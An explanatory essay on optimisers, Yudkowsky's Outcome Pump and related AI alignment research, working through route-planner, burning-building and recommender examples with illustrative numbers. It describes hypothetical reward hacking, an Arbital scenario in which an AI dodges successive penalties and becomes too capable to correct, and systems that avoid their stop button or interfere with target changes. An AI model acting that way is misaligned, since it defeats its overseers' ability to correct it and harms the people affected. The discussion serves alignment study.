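# Outcome pumps and optimisers over world models: systems that search for any path to a target

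## Targets, world models and search

An optimiser is a system that searches a set of possibilities for those that score high on a target. Chess programs and navigation apps are examples. Many optimisers search among predicted futures, using a world model to predict what will follow from each possible action and then choosing an action whose predicted result scores well. Researchers in AI safety worry about such systems mainly because of what a target leaves out. Most outcomes can be reached by many paths, where a path is the whole course of events, including side effects. A search that scores only the outcome ranks a harmless path and a ruinous one the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the extreme case in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) with the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that makes a stated outcome happen by whatever route physics allows.

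### Four parts and a schoolyard

A route planner's possible actions are the turns a car can make at each junction, which combine into routes. Its world model is a road map with predicted speeds, which it uses to calculate how long each route will take. Its target is a low travel time, and its selection rule is to return the route that scores best on that target.

Suppose three routes lead to the station. The high street takes 16 minutes, the canal road takes 13, and a route through a schoolyard takes 9. A planner that is working correctly will return the schoolyard route, because it is the fastest and the planner's score doesn't account for the children.

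A better world model would not help much, because its knowledge affects the planner's choice only where the target gives that knowledge some weight. If the model included the position of every child at a quarter to nine, the route would still take 9 minutes as long as the children didn't slow the car, so the choice would not change. If they did slow it, the planner might switch to the canal road, but only because the children would then count as congestion.

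The textbook version of this arrangement is the perfectly rational agent. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), describe an environment by a transition function, which takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. A world model is the system's approximation of that function, and it can be wrong. A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. To calculate this for each action, it multiplies the value of each possible result by the probability it gives that result, then adds up the products. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, so it need not be omniscient, but it does need unlimited computing time. For this reason, Russell and Subramanian say that no such agent exists outside trivial environments. A chess program guaranteed to find the right move might take 10^50 times too long. Real systems take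 shortcuts in the search, and their makers can also get the model or the target wrong.

Navigation apps seem to have faults in both their targets and their world models. According to Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* (2019), which reports on an article by the Berkeley transport researcher Jane Macfarlane, the apps typically minimise one driver's travel time, and their fairly crude models often miss details such as steep inclines and roads with schools on them. Communications of the ACM's *You Can Get There From Here* describes Hall Lane in Newtown, Connecticut, a road barely wide enough for two small cars to pass. It normally carries 125 to 150 vehicles a day, but whenever something blocked the nearby interstate, the apps sent about 600 drivers down it, some of them in heavy trucks and full-sized buses. During wildfires around Los Angeles in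 2017, some apps directed drivers into danger because they favoured roads that the fires had emptied.

The evidence so far doesn't show how common this is. Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic jam by GPS*, analysed 90 news stories about harm from navigation technology. In 59 of them the technology had moved traffic onto residential streets or shortcuts; 14 raised safety risks and 9 reported accidents. Because the researchers looked specifically for stories of harm, the counts show what kinds of harm occur but give little indication of how often. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* cites a Google simulation of Salt Lake City in which the company's routing did reduce travel time, the quantity the apps score, by 6.5% on average.

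The city of Berkeley couldn't change the navigation apps' target, so it changed the streets. It put giant flowerpots in intersections, which slowed the traffic. Those streets then became slower in the apps' data, and the apps stopped recommending them.

Engineers can also try to learn a fuller target from behaviour. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that infers a score from the routes people drive, on the theory that drivers trade time against things such as safety, hills and scenery. Worldwide, a planner that looked only at travel time reproduced the driver's exact route on 39% of trips. Manually designed penalties raised that to 43%, and the learned score to 50%. The trips came from people with navigation switched on, so some of the agreement may come from drivers following the app's directions. Even a perfect match would only mean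 that the score captured what drivers like, so it would account for the children only as far as drivers cared about them.

A route planner can only propose turns, which limits the damage it can do. Systems with a wider choice of actions raise further worries, including instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and continuing to operate, help achieve many different final goals.

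### Maximising and conditioning

The planner above maximises, meaning that it chooses the possibility with the highest score, however unusual. Another way to select is conditioning, which keeps only the futures that meet some condition and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Unlike maximising, conditioning needs a base distribution, which gives the probabilities of actions or futures before any selection. For routes, this could come from the habits of local drivers. Suppose that out of 1,000 drivers, 600 take the high street, 398 the canal road and 2 the schoolyard.

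| Route | Minutes | Drivers per 1,000 | Maximise | Condition: under 15 minutes | Condition: under 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High street | 16 | 600 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Canal road | 13 | 398 | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Schoolyard | 9 | 2 | 100% | 0.5% | 100% |

With a limit of 15 minutes, conditioning sends the car through the schoolyard one time in 200, while maximising sends it there every time. The base distribution already reflects most of what drivers know about where not to drive, so nobody has to write it into the target. With a limit of 10 minutes, only the schoolyard route meets the condition, so both rules choose it. Conditioning is therefore only as safe as the ordinary ways of meeting the condition, and there are practically none when ordinary behaviour almost never meets it.

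There is also a soft form, with no sharp cut-off. Multiply each option's base probability by exp(score/β), then rescale so that the results add up to one:

p(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here p₀ is the base distribution, r the score, Z the rescaling constant, and β a setting that controls how much the score counts. If the score is minus the travel time in minutes, the schoolyard route gets about 1.2% of the probability when β is 3 and about 94% when β is 0.5. Lowering β moves the system smoothly from imitating drivers to maximising the score.

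The computation required often determines which rule an engineer uses. The Google Maps work uses probabilistic methods in training, because they handle noisy human behaviour better than a planner built on the assumption that everyone takes the single best path. For live requests, it uses a fast graph search for the highest-scoring route, because sampling a route step by step from a learned policy would take too much computation.

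### Optimisation power in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a measure of how strongly a system has selected among possible outcomes. All possible outcomes are ranked by preference, and the measure is the base-2 logarithm of one over the share that are at least as good as the outcome the system achieved. If that share is 1 in 1,024, the result takes 10 bits, because 2^10 is 1,024. If it is one in a million, the result takes about 20 bits. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good.

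Measured against the habits of the 1,000 drivers, the canal road takes 1.3 bits of selection, since 400 of them do at least that well. The schoolyard takes 9 bits. The 10-minute limit went wrong because it required 9 bits of selection, which left driving through the schoolyard as the only way to comply.

The number of bits depends heavily on the choice of starting measure. If the three routes are weighted equally instead of by how many people drive them, the schoolyard drops from 9 bits to 1.6, though nothing physical has changed. Yudkowsky acknowledges this dependence, and his definition requires a measure over outcomes as well as a preference ordering. The ordering is also a problem, because any sequence of 30 coin flips counts as 30 bits of optimisation for a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky therefore attributes preferences to a system only when doing so shortens the total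 description of what happens.

Readers of the post raised other problems. One pointed out that the measure ignores how many trials the optimiser needed, so a lucky guess can score the same as a year of searching. Yudkowsky replied to another reader that he did not equate raw bits in some arbitrary domain with intelligence. A third reader noted that a 10-bit result can be evidence that no optimiser is present, if any optimiser that might be present would have achieved 100 bits. Fifteen years later, in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, mattmacdermott (2023) was still comparing several candidate measures and asking whether optimisation could ever get a standard unit like the one Claude Shannon gave to information. Bits are useful for comparing two selections against the same base distribution, but a figure quoted without a base distribution means little.

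### Reinforcement learning and Goodhart's law

So far, the target has been used to guide a search when a system makes a choice. A target can also be used earlier, to train the system. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely when a high numerical reward follows it. Developers use it on language models, where they face a practical version of the earlier choice between maximising and conditioning.

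Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from the objective of maximising expected reward. If one text has the highest reward, the optimal model produces only that text. They stress that this would happen even with a flawless reward, and that a language model which always gives the same perfect reply is still broken. The usual remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimal model under this penalised objective is exactly the soft form of conditioning given above, with the original model as the base distribution. In their terms, training updates a prior on the evidence that the reward supplies.

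*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) extends the point to rewards based on whether an answer is correct, as well as those based on human preferences. It adds that many algorithms in use only approximate the objective. The theorem describes the result of perfect training, and a real model may end up somewhere else.

In practice the reward is a proxy, often a second model trained to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses experiments by Gao and colleagues in which models trained with an explicit KL penalty gained more proxy reward at the same distance from the original model, but no more true reward. Staying close to the base distribution limits how far a bad reward can pull a model, but doesn't improve the reward itself.

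Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. Travel time is a decent guide to a good route among the roads people normally take, but it fails for the very fastest routes, because whatever makes them unusually fast may well be a reason to rule them out. Reward hacking is the version of this that occurs in trained systems, when a system scores well on the specified reward in a way its designers did not intend. A delivery robot would be reward hacking if it learned by trial and error to cut through the schoolyard because its reward counted only minutes.

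### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, described this worry before any of this vocabulary existed, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* on 6 May 1960. He retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200, then learns that factory machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. Wiener expected machines to be just as literal. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody would buy, and a machine trained on a war game with badly chosen rules could win on points at the cost of national survival. He thought speed increased the danger, because people might lack the information to step in before a fast and irrevocable action was over. They therefore had to be sure that the purpose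 they put into the machine was the one they really desired and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, and apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. That is true of the route planner, whose programmer wrote every rule that leads to the schoolyard, but Wiener's argument still applies because the programmer never thought of the schoolyard.

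## The Outcome Pump: how it selects a future

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump, a pocket device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The device isn't sentient and has no plan for bringing the outcome about. It has very little in it compared with the machines Samuel had in mind when he told Wiener that nothing comes out of a machine that a programmer has not put in.

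In the simplest use, the user connects the pump's sensors to a coin, specifies heads and flips. If the coin lands tails, time resets, so the only flip anyone sees is one that lands heads, although nothing pushes the coin. Other outcomes come about in the same way, and will look like luck to the user, as long as the laws of physics allow them and they aren't too unlikely.

Yudkowsky adds that, according to the physicists, any future containing a reset is inconsistent and so never happens, which means the device isn't killing earlier versions of its user. The coin comes up heads whether resets happen or are ruled out as inconsistent. Yudkowsky's essay *Causal Universes* separates this kind of time travel from the kind that changes history. J. K. Rowling's Harry Potter books use the first kind: there is only one stable history, and whatever a traveller does in the past has already happened.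 If travellers could change history, a big enough computer could simulate their universe by saving copies of its state as it ran.

### The mother in the burning building

The user in the story is in a wheelchair outside a burning building. Their elderly mother is inside, and nobody is near enough to hear a shout. The pump doesn't accept instructions in English, but it has 3D scanners and pattern-matching software. The user holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders for the software to match, then extends the selection to everything physically joined to them, which gives her whole body. Next the user sets the future function, which gives each outcome a probability of being reset, so that the probability falls as the mother gets further from the centre of the building. The user cries "Get my mother out of the building!" for luck and presses Enter.

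At first nothing seems to happen, and the user looks around for a fire engine or a strong runner who could carry their mother out. Then the gas main under the building explodes and hurls the mother's shattered body into the air, rapidly increasing its distance from the building's former centre. The device has a Regret Button, but a burning beam flattens the user before they can press it.

The pump has worked correctly. The user wanted the mother to live, but asked for her to be far from a point. According to Yudkowsky, the request sounded safe because people don't even consider plans they would rate as extremely bad. A passer-by might help or pretend not to hear, but would never think of blowing up the building.

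### The odds of each future

The mechanism comes down to one formula. Let p(x) be the probability that a future x would have without the pump, and let r(x) be its reset probability (r here is not a score). On any one run, the chance that x comes up and survives is p(x)(1 − r(x)). If the run resets, there is another run with the same chances. Calling the overall chance of a reset R, the probability that x is the future that finally survives is

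p(x)(1 − r(x)) · (1 + R + R² + …) = p(x)(1 − r(x)) / (1 − R)

The divisor is the same for every future, so each future occurs with probability proportional to p(x)(1 − r(x)). If resets never happen because they are inconsistent, removing the inconsistent futures and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to one gives the same result. Statisticians call this procedure rejection sampling.

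In Yudkowsky's example, the probability of a reset is 99% if a fair coin lands heads and 1% if it lands tails. The probability of getting heads without a reset is therefore 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and the probability of getting tails without a reset is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. This makes the odds 99 to 1 in favour of tails, which matches the figure in his post.

His other example is a mysterious machine that spits out money. The reset probability is 99.999999% for a $10 payout and 99.99999% for a $100 payout, so the outcome's chance of surviving rises from one in 100 million to one in 10 million. The pump therefore multiplies the odds of $100 against $10 by only ten. If the machine were a thousand times likelier to pay $10 without the pump, it would still pay $10 a hundred times as often with it. The survival chances start so low that, if they kept rising in proportion to the payout, they wouldn't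 reach 100% until the machine paid a billion dollars, so the user needn't know in advance how much the machine can pay.

The pump can select in any of the ways the route planner can, depending on the future function. If every reset probability is 0 or 1, it conditions. If a future's chance of avoiding a reset grows exponentially with its score, the pump uses the soft form of conditioning, and it approaches maximising as the growth gets steeper. Unlike the route planner, the pump has no world model. A route planner can send a car down a closed road that its map shows as open, but the pump selects based on what actually happens, or at least on what its sensors record.

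### Firefighter or gas main

The post gives no probabilities for the fire, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that without the pump there is a 98.8999% chance that the mother stays inside, a 1% chance that a firefighter carries her 20 metres out, a 0.1% chance that she falls from a window and lands 5 metres out, and a one-in-a-million chance that an explosion throws her 100 metres. The last three columns show the results under three settings of the pump. The first is a yes/no condition that she is outside. In the second, a future's chance of surviving the reset rises in proportion to her distance, and in the third it rises tenfold with every 10 metres.

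| Future | Distance | Without the pump | Condition: outside | In proportion to distance | Tenfold per 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays inside | 0 m | 98.8999% | 0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Firefighter | 20 m | 1% | 90.9% | 97.5% | 0.01% |
| Fall | 5 m | 0.1% | 9.1% | 2.4% | under 0.0001% |
| Explosion | 100 m | 0.0001% | 0.009% | 0.05% | 99.98% |

Under the yes/no condition, the three ways of getting out have a combined probability of 0.011001, and the firefighter accounts for 0.01 of it, or about 91%. The steepest setting multiplies each starting probability by ten for every 10 metres. The firefighter then has a weight of 0.01 × 100 = 1, and staying inside has a weight of just under 1. The explosion has a weight of 0.000001 × 10,000,000,000 = 10,000, which gives it nearly all of the probability.

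Several readers of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* objected that a pump would normally deliver the most likely path, and that the most likely way out of a burning building is a rescue. One asked how probable a nuclear bomb or an alien abduction was compared with firefighters arriving. Another said the post was wrong because only wishes that were very improbable to begin with are unsafe, and that even a 99% reset probability would not blow up a building that wasn't already likely to explode. The arithmetic supports this, since resetting every other outcome with 99% probability raises the odds of an explosion by at most a factor of 100, from one in a million to about one in 10,000.

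The objection holds for the yes/no condition, though the result is not entirely safe. Conditioning raises the probability of every way out by the same factor, here about 91. The firefighter is still ten times as likely as the fall, but there is now a one in eleven chance that she falls, and the probability of the explosion has risen from one in a million to one in 11,000. In an early exchange in the comments, one reader feared that a pump would greatly magnify the risk of remote disasters, such as a military plane crashing nearby with a nuclear weapon on board. Another replied that such disasters would remain very rare among all the ways of getting her out. Both can be right, because an outcome can become 91 times as likely and still be rare.

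A stricter yes/no condition fails in the same way as the route planner's 10-minute limit. If the user asks for more than 50 metres, only the explosion qualifies. The reader who called the post wrong made the same point with deadlines. A pump with 20 minutes to get her 100 metres away probably saves her, but one with 5 seconds may well do something like exploding the building, because no firefighter is that fast.

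The objection fails if the score is steep, because the explosion's extra 80 metres then raise its chance of surviving the reset by a factor of 100 million relative to the firefighter, while it is only 10,000 times less likely to begin with. Yudkowsky's story requires some such steepness. He says only that the future function makes the reset probability fall with distance, and if the chance of surviving rose in simple proportion, as in his money example, the firefighter would have a 97.5% probability. But he offers the future function as a way to get as high an outcome as possible, and a user who wants that will make it steep.

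A gentler exponential doesn't make her rescue likely either. With tenfold growth per 20 metres, the firefighter and the explosion each have a probability of about 8%, and she most likely stays inside. On these numbers, no rate of exponential growth gives the firefighter more than 9%, because any growth steep enough to make a 20-metre rescue more likely than staying put raises the probability of a 100-metre explosion by far more.

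The outcome also depends heavily on p(x), the probabilities before the pump acts. In the story, nobody is within earshot, so a rescue may be much less likely than 1%. If the chance of a firefighter rescue is one in ten million, the yes/no condition gives a 99.9% chance that she falls.

Readers disagreed about where these probabilities would come from. They can't just be the user's expectations, because the user never thought of the gas main. One reader suggested that they come from quantum physics. The pump would then work through tiny disturbances to particles, and setting off a chain reaction in the building might take less disturbance than bringing the fire brigade five minutes early. Another answered that brains are sensitive systems too, so a small disturbance might just as easily make the firefighters decide to come sooner. A third thought that neither explanation fitted Yudkowsky's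 remark that a powerful enough pump might have aliens show up by coincidence, since the aliens would have set out long before anyone pressed Enter. The post doesn't settle this. Mild wishes are fairly safe if physics makes ordinary rescues likely. But if everything except a few freak accidents is already fixed when the user presses Enter, the pump can only select among those accidents, even for a mild wish.

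### When the time machine breaks

Yudkowsky puts one limit on the device. If the user specifies something too unlikely, the time machine suffers a spontaneous mechanical failure before the outcome occurs. He doesn't explain why, but the formula suggests a reason. A broken time machine can't reset anything, so a future in which it breaks always survives. If f is the chance of a breakdown in ordinary use and Z is the chance that a run of the working pump survives, then the probability that the pump breaks is roughly f / (f + Z).

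Z is about 1 in 91 for the yes/no wish. For the steep wish it is about one in a million, assuming that a distance of 100 metres is never reset. A very reliable pump, which breaks once in a billion uses, would grant both wishes almost every time. A shoddy pump, which breaks once in 10,000 uses, would still grant the yes/no wish 99% of the time. On the steep wish it would break 99% of the time, most likely leaving the mother inside with her ordinary chances. The shoddy pump is much safer because it can supply only about 13 bits of selection before breaking becomes more likely than granting the wish. The firefighter takes fewer than 7 bits, while the explosion takes 20.

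The limit blocks improbable outcomes whether or not they are harmful, so it would also stop a user who wanted a fair coin to land heads 40 times in a row. A user could get round it by running pumps in groups of two or three, as one reader suggested, with each pump set to reset if any of the others fails. Three shoddy pumps that fail independently would break together only once in a trillion uses, which makes the explosion achievable again. The same reader wondered whether ten pumps spread around the world would bring about an astronomical threat big enough to destroy the planet, since little else could break them all at once.

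Another reader thought that corrupted sensor hardware might be the pump's most likely path. Suppose the scanner has a one in 100,000 chance of wrongly placing the mother 100 metres away while she is still inside. That future gets the same reset probability as the explosion but starts out ten times more likely, so it is usually the one that happens. The pump then registers complete success while the mother is still in the fire.

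### Time loops and postselection

In *Time Travel and Computing*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) studied a close relative of the pump, a computer with a component that sends signals back in time. He assumed that only self-consistent histories can occur. One of his examples is the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. A circuit receives a tour and compares its length with a limit. If the tour is short enough, the circuit outputs it unchanged, and otherwise it outputs the next tour on a list. The output is sent back in time to become the input. A tour that was too long would have to be identical to the next one on the list, which is a contradiction, so a tour within the limit appears as soon as someone switches the machine on. If there is no such tour, the circuit gets stuck in an undecided state. Moravec also expected that some odd accident,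 perhaps one that disabled the time machine, would always stop people from creating a paradox, much as Yudkowsky's pump breaks when a wish is too unlikely.

Postselection gives a similar power without time travel. Scott Aaronson, in *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time* (2005), defines it as the ability to throw away every run of a computation in which a chosen event fails to occur. For example, a computer could find values that make a long logical formula true by setting the variables at random and postselecting on the formula being true. Aaronson proved that a quantum computer with postselection could efficiently solve exactly the problems in the class PP, which includes deciding whether most settings of the variables make a formula true. He also describes "anthropic computing", in which people could get the same power by killing themselves in every universe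 where the computer fails, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right. One of Yudkowsky's readers proposed building an Outcome Pump on this principle, with a bomb that destroys everything around it whenever the outcome doesn't occur. Small faults matter in postselection, as they did with the pump's scanner. Aaronson warns that when one postselected computation relies on the result of another, any nonzero chance of error in the earlier one could grow without limit.

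### A third example of optimisation

Yudkowsky came to the idea of the pump while writing science fiction. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he recalls thinking in 2002 about how natural selection had produced human intelligence. He saw the two as opposites, because selection is blind and has to play everything out in reality, while intelligence can look ahead and simulate. Then he began a story about a physical effect that acted across time. If the effect constrained C to happen, then B, which led to C, also had to happen, and so did A, which led to B. The effect involved neither thought nor evolution, but it narrowed the possible outcomes as both do. This third example led him to the general notion of an optimisation process, one that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

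He preferred this description to the usual one, in which intelligence achieves goals. Talk of goals suggests someone who wants something, and can lead people to think that an AI might realise its goals weren't what its programmers really meant, which makes little sense for a pump. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he describes a real case of the same mistake, involving natural selection. Some early biologists expected selection for small subpopulations to make individuals restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed such selection in the laboratory, they got cannibalism, especially of immature females. Cannibals leave more offspring than animals that restrain their breeding, but the biologists had considered only the solutions they would have used themselves.

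A reader called Roko objected to treating minds in general as optimisation processes, which he equated with maximising a utility function. His counterexample was a program that outputs A, then B, then A again, forever. No fixed scoring of A and B explains why it keeps switching. Another reader answered that the program maximises a function that scores the whole alternating history highly. Roko replied that if scores can attach to whole histories, then every agent trivially maximises something. Yudkowsky agreed that humans aren't expected-utility maximisers but stood by his view. Roko's reply shows that calling something a maximiser can be uninformative. Describing a system as squeezing the future is more informative when there is a base distribution, such as the pump's p(x).

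The idea also led Yudkowsky to conclude that an AI goal system he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. It would have converted everything it could reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

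## Attempts to make the wish safe: added conditions, a stop button, understanding

The obvious way to repair the user's wish is to forbid the explosion. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky supposes that the user sets a reset probability of nearly 1 for any future in which the building's materials spread over too large a volume. The mother then falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user could forbid falls as well, and Yudkowsky drafts a mock-legal wish to show how such conditions would pile up. It asks for the mother to be outside the building, but not because the building exploded, its walls crumbled until it had no boundaries, or a rescue worker carried out her body after the fire burned out.

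### Patches and what they let through

The illustrative numbers for the fire show why such a list is hard to finish. Under the steepest setting, where a future's chance of surviving a reset rises tenfold with every 10 metres, the explosion had 99.98% of the probability. If it were the only possible freak accident, banning it would work fairly well, because a firefighter would rescue the mother about half the time and otherwise she would stay inside. But suppose there is also a one in ten million chance that a snapping crane cable flings her 90 metres and leaves the building intact. Banning the explosion raises the probability of that future from 1% to 98%. The user can ban crane cables too, but an accident that throws her 80 metres needs a starting chance of only one in 100 million to be as likely as the firefighter.

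Yudkowsky argues that the user is writing down the results of a judgement without the judgement itself. People foresee that blowing up a building with their mother in it would kill her, and they reject any plan that leads to her death. Their brains don't store a separate rule against blowing up the building. A wish that records these rejections one at a time becomes a lookup table with an entry for every possible path. He compares this to programming arithmetic by entering separate facts, such as 15 + 16 = 31, instead of programming addition.

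A shorter wish would state what the judgement depends on. The user wanted their mother to live, so perhaps the wish should say that. But they would also prefer her unburned to burned, and would rather a fireman led her out than a giant purple monster. They would reluctantly accept the death of the family dog to save her. Yudkowsky asks whether they would accept the death of a convicted murderer, or of two, or the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue, and whether the answer changes if she has a terminal illness and 18 months to live. Each answer depends on a value that the wish didn't mention. All these judgements together have a finite Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that would reproduce them), but he sees no reason to expect it to be small. He concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

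That claim is too strong for weak searches, and Yudkowsky exempts genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". The mild yes/no wish for the mother to be outside usually brought a firefighter, although it didn't mention dogs or Bach, because ordinary rescues harm neither. A wish needs to cover only the values that the selected paths might violate. Yudkowsky answers that nobody can tell in advance which values those are, and that the list grows as the device becomes more powerful. A stronger pump could use a nuclear weapon or throw her out of the Solar System, and a more intelligent genie could do something that no human would think of, just as no chimpanzee would think of a nuclear weapon.

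Researchers later named two parts of this argument. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, describes what happened with the crane cable. If a search ranks X highest and its designers penalise X, the new top-ranked option is often the one most like X that avoids the penalty. In the article's example, an AI with the goal of making people happy starts by telling jokes and helping landladies take out the rubbish. When it becomes capable enough to plan to give people heroin, its programmers add a penalty for that. The plan changes to cocaine, then to a new drug that is on nobody's list, then to a separate machine that administers heroin, then to paying humans to do it, and then to an advertising campaign for voluntary use. After one more penalty, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish and all seems well. Later it becomes too capable for anyone to edit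 against its will, and finds a way to make brains produce extreme levels of their own opiates. The period when all seemed well is worrying because the programmers would have seen the same behaviour if their last patch had really worked.

The pattern depends on a search that selects actions by their consequences, a domain with too many alternatives for anyone to list, and a target that only approximates what people value. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because anyone can check that none of the other eight squares has the same effect. A chess program doesn't need endless patches about what counts as a good position, because its programmers can define checkmate exactly.

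A commenter named Paul agreed that such patches look doomed, but he thought reasonable people wouldn't build a system that maximises X minus an ad hoc penalty, so the argument counts against that design and has little bearing on others. The entry's author replied that they probably disagreed about whether advanced systems will end up taking the maximum of something over a rich space of options, whatever their designers intend. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers a compromise in which the system learns patches that cover more than the case that prompted them. According to Arbital, this is doubtful too, since a set of examples labelled "not what we meant" would probably miss some of the ways an outcome can be bad.

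Arbital's *Edge instantiation* explains that the options left after each added condition tend to be strange because the highest-scoring option usually lies at an extreme edge of what is possible. When the AI researcher Bill Hibbard suggested training AIs to make humans smile, Yudkowsky replied that the result would be a universe full of tiny molecular smiley faces. Maximising the number of smiles pushes the size of each one to its minimum. Ambiguity about what counts as a smile wouldn't produce this by itself, since a smile picked at random would probably look normal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has similarly observed that, in optimisation generally, whatever the target leaves unconstrained tends to go to an extreme value.

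A yes/no target was the main thing that made the pump safe, but it doesn't remove this pressure from a planner. Suppose an AI scores 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Pouring in four buckets gives a 99.9% chance of success. Building many helper machines that keep refilling the cauldron, in case one breaks or someone removes the water, raises the chance to 99.99%, so a maximiser builds the machines and floods the room. The pump would only condition on a full cauldron, and nothing unusual happens in most futures where the cauldron is full.

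### A theorem about omitted features

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete target is bound to do harm. In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. A robot's target includes only J of them, where J < L. The attributes compete for resources, which the model represents with a constraint function C(s) that rises with every attribute. Only states s with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot moves the world continuously through possible states, and the value of its target eventually gets as high as it can or grows without limit. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot works.

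Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and overall value is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers put only revenue and engagement in the target. The system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and none of the four can go below zero.

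| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Target | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part-way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Target at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system makes things better up to the middle row, and designers who evaluated it then would have good reason to be pleased with their target. Optimising the same target further leaves them worse off than when they started.

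The floor at zero limits the damage in this case. To see what happens with lower floors, take two attributes x and y that trade one for one, so that x + y ≤ 0, and let the harm from a shortage of either double with each unit:

U = −2^(−x) − 2^(−y)

At x = y = 0, the value is −2. A robot whose target is x alone moves to x = 5 and y = −5, where the value is about −32, and then to x = 10 and y = −10, where it is about −1,024. If y could not go below −5, the value would stop falling at about −32.

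The general theorem mainly requires that, for every level of value u, the possible states worth at least u form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Suppose this condition holds, and take any continuous target that rises with each attribute it mentions but omits at least one. Then for any level u and any omitted attribute, full optimisation brings the value down to u or below if the floor on that attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, there is at least one incomplete target for which this result does not hold.

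The proof starts with the state that scores best on the target among all possible states worth at least u. Lowering an omitted attribute frees resources, which can be used to raise an attribute that the target mentions. The resulting state scores higher than any state worth at least u, so if a robot keeps raising its score, the value of the state it reaches must eventually fall below u and stay there.

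This result supports Yudkowsky's point more generally than his story does, since it needs no freak accidents and applies to every incomplete target, however sensibly chosen. But it depends on attributes competing for resources. In the model, a loss in any omitted attribute frees resources the robot can use, whereas the death of the family dog wouldn't obviously move the mother further from the building. The theorem also covers only where optimisation ends up, not how long it takes to get there, so a system that stops early may do only good.

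Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies work in their model. If the robot must keep every unmentioned attribute unchanged, and its target scores the mentioned ones as the human would, any gain on the target is also a gain for the human. They concede that this is hard to arrange when the attributes are numerous and unknown.

The human could also check in at regular intervals and either replace the target or switch the robot off. Without further assumptions, the robot might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, so the best result the human can guarantee is zero, by switching it off immediately. The human can do better if the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers unmentioned attributes only to raise mentioned ones. The human can then choose the J attributes that currently bring the most value per unit of resources, let the robot improve those for a while, and choose again.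 Each step is a guaranteed improvement if the robot changes the world only a little between checks. The improvements can continue until the top-ranked attributes are equally worth increasing.

If the human frequently gives the robot new targets and the robot is banned from affecting anything else, the world reaches the human's optimum. The human still has to know what matters most at each step, and the robot must not interfere with the human's ability to change its target.

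### The Regret Button

The pump has a Regret Button that lets its user object to an outcome. Every future function automatically gives a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which someone presses the button, which is meant to make the pump avoid anything upsetting enough to prompt a press. But this favours futures in which the user can't press the button as well as those in which the user is content. In the story, the falling beam leaves the user unable to press it.

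Suppose further, for illustration, that the user presses the button after 999 out of 1,000 explosions, that a beam kills them first in the remaining one, and that a press cuts a future's chance of surviving by a factor of a million. Under the steepest setting, the button reduces the probability of an explosion from 99.98% to about 83%, but the user is dead in nearly all the explosions that remain. The button therefore raises the user's own risk of being killed from 0.1% to 83%.

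For the mild yes/no wish, the same button helps a lot. If the user presses it after 999 out of 1,000 falls, the probability of a fall drops from 9% to about 0.01%, and the firefighter comes almost every time. In many ordinary futures nobody has a reason to press the button, so the pump rarely selects a future in which nobody is able to press it.

Yudkowsky adds that the user can't remember ever pressing the button. This gives little reassurance, because the user would also have no memory of a press if the pump had been avoiding one in some other way, such as by selecting futures where the button jams or the user never finds out about the harm.

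### A system that leaves its off switch alone

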